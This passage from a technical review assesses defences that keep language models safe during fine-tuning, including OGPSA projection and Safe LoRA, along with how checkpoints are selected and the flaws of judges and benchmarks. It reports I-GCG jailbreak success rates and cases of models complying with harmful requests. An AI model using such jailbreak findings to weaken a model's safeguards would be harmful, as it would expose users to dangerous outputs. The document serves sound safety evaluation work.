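| Qwen, DPO | 16.7 | 31.4 | 24.4 | 34.9 |
| Qwen, SFT then DPO | 34.0 | 42.7 | 47.1 | 48.5 |
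| Llama, SFT | 20.2 | 31.5 | 29.3 | 29.3 |
| Llama, DPO | 4.5 | 24.9 | 14.7 | 21.0 |
| Llama, SFT then DPO | 19.7 | 33.0 | 31.4 | 28.6 |

With all ten benchmarks included, OGPSA wins all six comparisons. Without SimpleQA, it wins three, ties one and loses two. Its advantage is most robust in DPO.

The average over nine benchmarks isn't neutral either, because WildChat dominates it. The untouched Qwen refused only 16% of WildChat's toxic messages, so every extra refusal counts heavily. Dropping WildChat as well gives 14.3% for plain SFT and 15.3% for OGPSA. Averaging the changes in percentage points over all ten benchmarks gives 9.9 for SFT and 10.2 for OGPSA. Which method scores higher depends on how the changes are averaged, and Sun and colleagues advise readers to interpret the average alongside the individual scores.

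The comparison with GPM, the continual-learning method that protects stored activations, is just as fragile. GPM's average gain on Qwen after SFT was 32.6%, below OGPSA's 39.1%. Without SimpleQA, GPM's average gain was 43.8%, slightly above OGPSA's 42.5%.

### What the separate benchmarks support

In plain points, projection cost Qwen an average of 2.3 on the four safety tests and saved it an average of 2.0 on the six general ones. A model with slightly less safety training might have made the same exchange. Sun and colleagues didn't train one, but they did average the SFT model's weights with the original's, which produces a milder version of the same training. This merged model scored 45.60 on WildChat and 61.74 on IFEval. A straight line between the merged and SFT models gives a rough estimate of what plain training would have cost at OGPSA's level of safety:

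| Benchmark | Estimate at OGPSA's WildChat score | Estimate at OGPSA's StrongReject score | OGPSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 58.9 | 57.9 | 63.0 |
| SimpleQA | 1.3 | 1.0 | 3.6 |
| MMLU | 72.2 | 72.1 | 73.2 |
| AdvGLUE | 71.0 | 70.0 | 69.7 |

This is better evidence for projection than the average gain is. At equal safety, OGPSA kept four to five more points of instruction following and most of the willingness to answer factual questions that was otherwise lost. The gain on MMLU is within the noise, and there was no gain on AdvGLUE. The estimate still relies on single runs and assumes that scores change evenly between two points. Averaging the weights in several proportions would replace that assumption with measurements, without further training.

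I-GCG, a jailbreak that automatically searches for an effective suffix, succeeded on 82% of prompts against the original Qwen, 32% after SFT and 26% after SFT with projection. These rates are consistent with a test of 50 prompts, in which case the two SFT results would differ by three prompts. After DPO, the rates were 54% without projection and 24% with it, a difference that is harder to attribute to chance.

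### Choosing checkpoints by accuracy

Vishnubhotla and colleagues (June 2026) argue that studies of fine-tuning and safety use arbitrary settings. The papers on SaLoRA and Safe LoRA, for example, differ in which layers they adapt and in adapter size, learning rate and number of training passes. They also measure harm with different questions and judges. A developer would choose the training settings by checking accuracy on the task, so Vishnubhotla and colleagues do the same and then measure safety.

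They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-3-4B and Qwen-3-8B on five datasets. Four have answers that a program can check: GSM8K, ARC's multiple-choice science questions, a set of harder science questions (Science10k), and BoolQ's yes-or-no reading questions. The fifth is Alpaca. For each pair of model and dataset, they tried two adapter ranks and two choices of layers, and saved a checkpoint after each of five passes. Their safety test combined 1,840 harmful prompts from four collections, with Llama Guard 3 as the main judge. They tested only one defence, Safe LoRA. SaLoRA and AsFT appear in the paper as background.

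The plain LoRA results come from the most accurate checkpoint, and the Safe LoRA results come from both the most accurate checkpoint and the safest one. Before fine-tuning, the harmful rates were 9.39% for Llama-1B, 5.11% for Llama-8B, 27.01% for Qwen-4B and 6.80% for Qwen-8B.

| Task and model | Accuracy before | LoRA | Safe LoRA, most accurate | Safe LoRA, safest | Harmful rate, LoRA | Safe LoRA, most accurate | Safe LoRA, safest |
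|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama-1B | 9.70 | 35.78 | 32.68 | 31.08 | 11.23 | 7.23 | 5.74 |
| GSM8K, Llama-8B | 45.94 | 68.46 | 67.78 | 49.73 | 6.93 | 3.18 | 2.50 |
| GSM8K, Qwen-4B | 57.70 | 72.78 | 79.08 | 78.09 | 8.46 | 6.94 | 6.59 |
| GSM8K, Qwen-8B | 44.43 | 76.80 | 81.58 | 70.96 | 7.03 | 5.86 | 5.11 |
| Science10k, Llama-1B | 26.13 | 55.40 | 47.40 | 46.33 | 10.76 | 8.27 | 5.98 |
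| Science10k, Llama-8B | 48.07 | 74.07 | 69.93 | 67.73 | 3.62 | 6.72 | 3.29 |
| Science10k, Qwen-4B | 29.47 | 75.27 | 76.80 | 76.80 | 14.15 | 8.31 | 8.31 |
| Science10k, Qwen-8B | 23.73 | 77.73 | 75.93 | 67.80 | 5.71 | 9.74 | 6.57 |
| ARC, Llama-1B | 19.28 | 68.64 | 67.61 | 63.50 | 10.65 | 4.77 | 3.06 |
| ARC, Llama-8B | 76.35 | 85.60 | 85.60 | 82.78 | 6.51 | 5.17 | 1.75 |
| ARC, Qwen-4B | 78.15 | 86.89 | 85.86 | 84.83 | 48.74 | 5.75 | 4.48 |
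| ARC, Qwen-8B | 86.38 | 91.00 | 91.77 | 91.52 | 35.76 | 18.62 | 18.33 |
| BoolQ, Llama-1B | 42.12 | 87.31 | 86.56 | 85.25 | 17.14 | 17.12 | 12.76 |
| BoolQ, Llama-8B | 72.00 | 90.81 | 90.69 | 90.44 | 7.78 | 10.02 | 7.11 |
| BoolQ, Qwen-4B | 87.19 | 90.06 | 89.94 | 88.00 | 5.18 | 5.21 | 4.52 |
| BoolQ, Qwen-8B | 87.25 | 91.31 | 90.94 | 90.31 | 7.10 | 8.16 | 6.49 |

Choosing the checkpoint by accuracy reduces the safety loss that Safe LoRA is meant to repair. In 13 of the 16 settings, plain LoRA's harmful rate was at most 2.7 points above the untouched model's, and sometimes well below it. Safety usually got worse during the first two passes and then recovered, while accuracy kept rising, so the most accurate checkpoint tended to come late in the run, when the model was safer.

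Safe LoRA's benefit also becomes less certain. Its most accurate checkpoint had a harmful rate at least a point lower than plain LoRA's in ten settings, at least a point higher in four, and about the same in two. Its safest checkpoint was nearly always safer than plain LoRA, but the table omits plain LoRA's safest checkpoint, so that comparison favours Safe LoRA.

The comparison also hides how much learning a defence removes when the task was easy. Qwen-4B's accuracy on BoolQ dropped about two points, from 90.06 with plain LoRA to 88.00 with the safest Safe LoRA checkpoint. But fine-tuning had added only 2.87 points, so the defence removed 72% of the gain. On GSM8K, the safest checkpoint for Llama-8B kept 17% of the gain, while the most accurate one kept 97% and was almost as safe. Dividing the loss by the gain makes easy and hard tasks comparable, but the ratio is unreliable when the gain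 is only two or three points.

Accuracy is also an imperfect measure. The unmodified Llama-3.1-8B scored 45.94% on GSM8K in this study but 73.80% in the SafeMERGE experiments. Vishnubhotla and colleagues extract answers with fixed text patterns and acknowledge that differences in format could make the measured accuracy too low. Some of the gain from fine-tuning may therefore come from the model learning how to format its answers.

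They also kept the learning rate fixed at $2 \times 10^{-4}$. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) found that harmfulness rose as the learning rate increased above $5 \times 10^{-5}$, then levelled off, and suggests a lower rate as a simple defence. An experiment that compares projection with plain training at only one learning rate can't rule out that plain training at a lower rate would have done as well as projection.

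### What refusal counts and judges miss

The keyword search that Hsu and colleagues used to count successful attacks can miss harmful replies and count harmless ones. One prompt in the capability study asked for help destroying the evidence of a killing. The original Llama-3.1-8B began with a refusal but then gave tips, so a keyword search would count its reply as a refusal. After training on BoolQ, the model replied only "FALSE", which a keyword search would count as a successful attack.

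A judge model handles the first answer better but not the second, since Llama Guard labelled both unsafe. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that Qwen models trained on ARC often answered harmful prompts with a single letter, and that Llama Guard flagged many of these replies. This casts doubt on the largest improvement in the table, Qwen-4B's drop from 48.74% to 5.75% on ARC. Safe LoRA made the model's answers more coherent, so much of the drop may come from the judge's mistakes. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always reporting perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is according to another language model, because high values are a sign that the safety scores may be unreliable. They also suggest rewriting safety prompts in the format of the task.

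A model can also comply with a harmful request without producing harmful text. Fraser and colleagues asked their models for insults to use at a family dinner. Mistral produced a list of abuse, and Llama produced a harmless sentence about the economy. The SORRY-Bench judge marked both as compliance, but a toxicity classifier scored Mistral's response 0.90 and Llama's 0.04.

The choice of measure may explain a disagreement between the two studies, which come from the same institution. Fraser and colleagues found that further training raised compliance or left it unchanged, while the capability study found that harmfulness usually fell in later passes. The capability study measured both for Llama-1B and found that they could move in opposite directions. The studies also used different learning rates and mostly different data, so the measure is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

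The measured change in safety also depends on the choice of prompts, and a result on one set may not hold on another. After GSM8K training, Llama-8B's harmful rate was well below its original level on SORRY-Bench but above it on a set of clearly malicious prompts from BeaverTails.

*Jagged Judges* (2026) describes an inexpensive way to check a judge model. The tester adds a random 64-character string to the judge's instructions, tells the judge to ignore it, and repeats this with new strings. The string has no meaning, so any change in verdict is the judge's error. The judge's sampling stays at its most deterministic setting, which avoids the accuracy loss that a higher temperature can cause. The share of verdicts that flip indicates how large a difference between two methods must be to be meaningful. A stable judge can still be wrong, so some verdicts need checking by hand.

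None of these checks would reveal a model that refuses too much. Like Sun and colleagues, Vishnubhotla and colleagues used only the unsafe prompts in XSTest, on which a model that refused every request would get a perfect score. Running XSTest's 250 harmless prompts, as Ponkshe and colleagues did, takes minutes.

### Comparing defences under one protocol

Rankings also depend on how much of the training data is harmful. *SafeTuneBed* (2025), a toolkit for running defences under shared conditions, tested harmless data and mixtures with 5% and 30% harmful examples across seven tasks. With harmless data, the attack success rate reached 39% for models trained with Lisa, but stayed between 12% and 25% for those trained with plain LoRA or Vaccine, which hardens a model before fine-tuning. With heavily poisoned data, Lisa did better than both. A provider with mostly honest customers would therefore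 choose a different defence from one that expects attacks.

A method can have the lowest harmful score and still have learned little. Yang and colleagues report a comparison in which Safe LoRA had the lowest harmful score of any method but a significant drop in task performance.

### Which models the tests cover

Most published tests of projection use models with 1 to 9 billion weights from four families: Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma. Niu and colleagues trained two models, and Sun and colleagues trained one Llama model and three sizes of Qwen. The largest model tested is Llama-2-13B-Chat, which the SaLoRA group used. The newest are the Qwen-3 models in the capability study, which tested only Safe LoRA.

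*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* is a better template, though it studies freezing layers instead of projection. The study tested six models of 7 to 14 billion weights from four separately pretrained lineages, including OLMo and Yi alongside the more commonly used models. It varied the number of harmful examples from 5 to 100 and used three training seeds in every condition.

No published test of projection seems to cover a model larger than 13 billion weights, and results on small models may not carry over to larger ones. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, tested attacks and defences under the same conditions and found that attack strength did not rise or fall steadily with model size. How well a defence worked depended on the model's architecture and how well aligned it was at the start.

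Commercial models are even harder to test. Customers can't edit the gradients or see what else the provider does, so only the provider could compare a projected run with an unprojected one. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, its harmfulness followed a very different pattern from that of the open models, and they suspect that OpenAI applies additional safety measures during or after training.
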